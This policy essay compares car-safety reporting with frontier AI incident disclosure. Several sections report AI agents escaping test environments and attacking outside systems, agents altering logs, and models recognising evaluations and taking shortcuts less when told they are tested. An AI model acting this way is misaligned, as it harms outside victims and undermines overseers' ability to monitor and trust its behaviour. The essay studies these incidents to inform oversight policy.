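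Companies' first accounts were often incomplete. Cruise left out the dragging, Waymo's recall addressed one cause of its cars passing school buses when there was at least one other, and Anthropic's count of cases rose from three to four. Only Cruise faced a criminal charge over its account. The others seem instead to have stopped searching too soon, and a penalty for lying would not fix that.

The companies that publish the most also give their critics the most to work with. Anyone can see that Waymo does much better at junctions than in rear-end crashes, but nobody can make that comparison for Tesla. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) could call the limits of the Hugging Face investigation "terrifying" because Wijk and colleagues had published those limits with OpenAI's consent.

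Companies behave this way because they hold the evidence about their own products, whether those are cars or AI models, so rules against these habits carry over to AI fairly directly. The comparison is weaker where a rule for cars relies on something specific to driving.

### Incident counts without miles

Nearly every useful figure about car safety is a number of crashes divided by a number of miles. AI developers have no agreed unit to divide by, and the choice of unit can change the answer enormously. Three searches for much the same thing, a model acting against real outsiders during a cyber test, show the range:

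| Search | Incidents found | Logs or runs covered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | about 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's July search of its own tests | 3 | about 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 4 | about 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The counts come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (both 2026). The highest rate is about 25 million times the lowest, though none of the three is false. The models differed, and AISI had deliberately connected its tests to the internet and switched off the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's wider search included many kinds of log unrelated to hacking, and in most of them the model probably had no chance to attack anyone.

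A developer could quote the last row and sound extremely safe, much as Tesla did with its Autopilot mileage.

An AI rule therefore needs a unit that measures opportunities for incidents, such as the number of runs in which an agent had both hacking tools and a live internet connection. Developers would report that number alongside their incident counts, with separate figures for testing, internal use and customer use. They could still lower their incident rate by running thousands of easy tasks, and differences in tasks would make rankings of companies doubtful. The figures would be more useful for tracking one developer from quarter to quarter. If its incidents doubled while the number of opportunities stayed level, an official would have good reason to ask why.

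### Incidents without witnesses

A car crash on a public road usually leaves a wreck, a police report and witnesses, while an AI agent's break-in may leave only a log on the developer's server. Anthropic's fourth case happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August. Its July search had relied on AI agents to search the logs, and they missed a set of tests that also had internet access.

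An AI incident can also become public without anyone knowing whose system was responsible, whereas the maker of a car in a crash is usually easy to identify. Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, and only four days later did OpenAI work out that the agent was its own.

Safety regulators in other industries collect scattered evidence by taking reports from many kinds of people. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife, which estimated that 91% were reported to the American aviation authority's systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others also received some. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%.

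Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposed a similar mix for AI, with mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from professionals and a channel open to everyone. They found that voluntary reporting alone had left health care with incidents missing from its records and data that nobody could compare. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models wanted protection for whistleblowers and legal "safe harbors" for outside evaluators.

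SB 53 covers only part of this because its whistleblower protection leaves out contractors. One outside partner had built the tests behind all four of Anthropic's cases, and its staff were as well placed as anyone to notice.

Victims also need a way to report incidents. If Hugging Face had reported the attack to a public office on 16 July, with the times and network addresses it had recorded, the office could have asked every large developer to check its logs for those addresses and answer under oath. OpenAI might have recognised its own agents sooner, and the owner of the German website that agents hijacked in May might not have had to wait for a news agency to make the connection. Such reports would not catch a developer outside the law's reach, or an agent running on a stranger's computer.

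AI logs can often be searched again later, which gives AI one advantage over driving. Anthropic scanned 481 million logs for signs of internet access, had its Claude model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further case as serious. A reporting rule could require developers to search their old logs whenever someone discloses a new kind of incident. This would work only if developers keep logs that agents cannot alter, and OpenAI's agents have managed to alter logs.

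### No agency that can order a recall

Carmakers start most recalls themselves, knowing that NHTSA could order one. No US federal agency has that power over AI models, and SB 53's reporting rules don't give it to California.

Even government testing depends on the developer's agreement. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it bypassed the British testing body, AISI, for the first time (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). An American carmaker can't decline NHTSA's tests once its car is on sale.

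Disclosure rules are weaker when the government can't act on what it learns, and a better reporting form won't fully make up for that. Amodei's plan and California's November proposals would both let a government stop some AI work, but neither is law.

The recall system's filing requirement would transfer to frontier AI without any such power. Waymo's school-bus recall was valuable because the filing made the company state the cause, the dates and the number of cars. A developer could have the same duty to file when it withdraws, restricts or retrains a model because of an incident or a failed safety test. The notice would name the versions affected, the fault, the date the developer learned of it and the remedy.

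The duty to give notice should depend on what the developer does. If it applied only after the developer admitted a "defect", the developer could always decide that there was none. Developers adjust their models constantly, and a notice for each change would make the important ones hard to find. Requiring notices only for changes that follow an incident or a failed test would reduce the number, but it would also give developers a reason to describe a safety fix as routine maintenance.

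### What a record with no disasters can prove

Small crashes are common enough to teach something every month. Disasters are rare, and a long run without one proves less than it seems to. The reasoning takes four steps:

1. Suppose an event happens at a steady rate of *r* per mile, and each event is independent of the others.
2. The chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*).
3. The highest rate that still fits a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3.
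4. The upper limit on the rate is therefore three divided by the number of miles.

If a fleet drove 270 million miles without a death, about as far as Waymo's cars have driven, the 95% upper confidence limit on its death rate would be 3 ÷ 270,000,000, or about 1.1 per 100 million miles. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles, so that record would not be enough to show that the fleet kills fewer people than human drivers do. Showing that it was ten times safer would take about three billion miles without a death. Waymo's claim about injuries is much firmer because injury crashes happen often enough to measure their rate.

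Catastrophic AI risk has no clear unit of exposure like miles driven. Nobody knows whether to count models, users, days or tasks, and the obvious choices give useless answers. If developers had released 30 frontier models without a catastrophe, the rule of three would show only that the risk was below about 10% per model, with 95% confidence. This calculation also assumes that the next model is like the last 30, but developers release new models because they can do more. Waymo's software changes too, so its mileage data have a milder form of the same problem.

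A rule for AI therefore has to collect evidence from before the harm. Wei and Heim divide an incident's history into hazards, situations, near misses and harm events. Most of SB 53's reporting duty starts at harm events, and there will be almost none of those to count. Reports of unauthorised escapes from test environments would give officials many more events to learn from. The California working group likewise argued that evidence for policy should include modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as well as observed harm.

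Near misses do not warn of every danger equally well. An agent's escape from its test environment is a small version of a larger loss of control, so counting escapes makes sense. But someone may use a model to plan a biological attack without a near miss that anybody recognises. For that danger, tests of what the model can do have to take the place of incident records, even though they measure only ability. A rule that required developers to report only incidents would miss this danger.

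### Models that suspect a test

AI models have developed the ability to recognise tests without anyone programming it in. A Waymo car, by contrast, drives the same way whether or not an insurer will later count its crashes. Volkswagen's diesels did recognise an emissions test, but only because engineers had written software to do so.

In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese account of findings that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months, Chow (2026) reported in June in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning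 to ‘game’ safety tests*.

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else, so the 96% does not show that the results are wrong. The evidence on whether behaviour changes is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs of a task. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and its author calls the result very tentative.

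OpenAI researchers found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the description was accurate.

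These findings may be compatible, because peralice's added line also hinted at what the test measured. If so, a model's guess about what a test measures matters more than its suspicion that it is being tested. OpenAI's result is reassuring, but it also serves the company's interests, and outsiders can't check it without records of real use that only OpenAI has.

System cards can leave readers unable to tell whether safety results are too good or too bad. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to an actual choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The system card gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

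Waymo's public record comes from real driving, so it largely avoids the problem of tests that don't reflect real use. Frontier developers' published evidence comes mostly from staged tests, so a disclosure rule should require them to compare the results with real use. For each important safety test, the developer would report how the model behaved in similar situations with real users and whether it did better or worse than in the test. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use, so the requirement is practical for at least one company. Auditors would have to check the comparison inside the developer's systems, since the records include customers' private work.

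### Details that could help an attacker

Publishing how a Tesla missed a junction might help a competitor such as Ford, but if a company publishes how its AI model broke a security system, a criminal might use the information and could do harm before anyone has repaired the system.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so a software update can't simply remove them. The remedy is to move to newer standards that rest on different mathematics. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to publish and when.

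They disclosed that the weaknesses exist, that the newer standards are unaffected and that they expect to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. They withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery.

Withholding the methods is clearly right, but the dates are harder to judge. An exact timeline might help rivals work out which generation of model can make such a discovery, but without one the public can't check the companies' statement that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". The government presumably can, which is a reason to give an official the dates immediately and publish them later.

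The reporting rules also don't cover the announcement, because a dangerous discovery during a properly run test fits none of SB 53's four kinds of incident. Such a discovery has no real equivalent in the car industry, since testing a car does not make other people's cars less safe. An AI rule needs a separate channel for reporting these findings to officials who can warn whoever has to fix the problem.

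The fixed list of public fields that would help with Tesla's crash reports therefore needs an exception for AI. An official outside the company should be able to delay publishing a field when it would expose people to attack. The delay should last for a stated period and end unless the official renews it. Security researchers often hold back the details of a flaw until a fix is available. The exception should be defined narrowly, because almost any account of a misbehaving agent contains something an attacker might conceivably use.

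### Copies beyond the developer's reach

A carmaker can write to the owners of a defective car or update the car's software over the air. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can go further and withdraw it from everyone at once. If the developer has released the model's files or a thief has copied them, it can do nothing about those copies.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models after training. Fifteen already have working commercial technology, but much of it relies on companies that host models, such as cloud providers, which cannot see a model running on someone's own machine. People can also remove a downloaded model's built-in controls by retraining it, although controls outside the model can survive if it runs on a hosted service. None of the twenty was adequate against a state with strong technical skills.

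Once a model can be downloaded, safety information comes too late to support a recall. The developer should have to publish its safety tests before releasing the files, and those tests should include a version deliberately retrained to remove the safeguards. Carmakers do not have to test for owners who remove the brakes, but a car without brakes mainly endangers people nearby, while anyone can copy an altered model.

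Theft of model weights needs a stricter reporting rule than SB 53's, which applies only after a death or injury. By then the copies may have been in use for months. A developer should report a theft when it happens, because nobody can reverse it.

Ansari also points out that laws that identify risky models by the computing power used to train them can miss models that gain ability later. A developer can get more from a smaller model by running it longer on each question or generating many answers. California's threshold is somewhat like regulating cars by the size of the factory. It identifies the biggest producers easily, but it should not be the only test of which models need a published safety report.

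### Whether fear held back driverless cars

A different reading of the same decade holds that the United States was too cautious about driverless cars and is about to repeat the mistake with AI. R Street's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, by Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, makes the case in roughly these steps:

1. In 2017 Congress considered two bills, the SELF DRIVE Act and the AV START Act, that would have created a national framework for driverless cars and overridden some state rules.
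2. Safety groups, unions, trial lawyers and insurers opposed them, and the bills failed.
3. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024.
4. Driverless cars have since proved safer than human drivers, so introducing them earlier would have saved lives.
5. States are now considering over 1,500 AI proposals, which could delay useful technology in the same way. Congress should therefore stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models.

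The general point that delay can kill people is right, and nobody holds hearings on the deaths it causes. Evidence from Waymo and IIHS also supports the claim that some driverless cars are now safer than the average driver. Frazier and Thierer do not blame opponents for all the deaths.

Earlier action could probably have saved only a small number of lives in those years, however. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, or over 21 trillion in seven years. Even if driverless cars never killed anyone, they would have needed to do about 1% of that driving, some 210 billion miles, to prevent 1% of the deaths. That is almost 800 times what Waymo's cars have ever driven, and Waymo still owns only about 3,900 cars. A federal law could have removed some obstacles, but it could not have made the technology ready in 2018, the year an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The argument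 is stronger for the coming decade, when a proven system could spread much faster.

R Street's argument is also about permission to operate, which is different from disclosure. NHTSA estimates that crash reporting costs the industry about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $250 a report. That expense has not kept any robotaxi off the road. R Street wants "real-world results, not speculative fears" to guide policy. Such results exist for driverless cars because NHTSA made companies report crashes and Waymo published the number of miles its cars had driven.

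The complaint about conflicting state laws is partly justified, and Fung and his co-authors also wanted a single federal standard for driverless cars. It applies less to incident reports from frontier developers, since New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident. If Congress overrode the states without a disclosure rule of its own, the public would be left with the White House accord, which has no announced means of enforcement.

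Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser who wrote the 2023 essay in IEEE Spectrum, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same industry. She had urged the Senate to regulate AI in vehicles in 2016, weeks before Joshua Brown died in a Tesla on Autopilot. She wants agencies to set the conditions in which an AI system may operate and issue permits accordingly, rather than leave companies to police themselves. She does not want a ban, and calls even demanding a pause irresponsible.

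Cummings disagrees most sharply with R Street about human error. Frazier and Thierer write that people cause the overwhelming majority of crashes and that robots do not get drunk, drowsy or distracted. Cummings responds to the usual figure of 94% by noting that NHTSA itself described the driver's error as only the last event in a chain of causes. She argues that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, where it is harder to spot.

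Events since 2023 support each of them in part. Waymo's record makes her doubts about the overall safety of driverless cars look too pessimistic, at least for Waymo in the cities it serves. Her account of how such cars fail has held up better. The software change that sent Waymo's cars past school buses reached thousands of vehicles, while a distracted driver affects only one. An AI developer that updates a model used by millions of people can spread a mistake even more widely.

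The permits that Cummings wants could cause the kind of delay that R Street fears, because a company has to wait for a permit. Most reporting duties do not make companies wait. The main exception is a safety report due on the day of release, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gives a rough idea of the delay that could cause. If Google had held the model back until its model card was ready, users would have got it about three weeks later.
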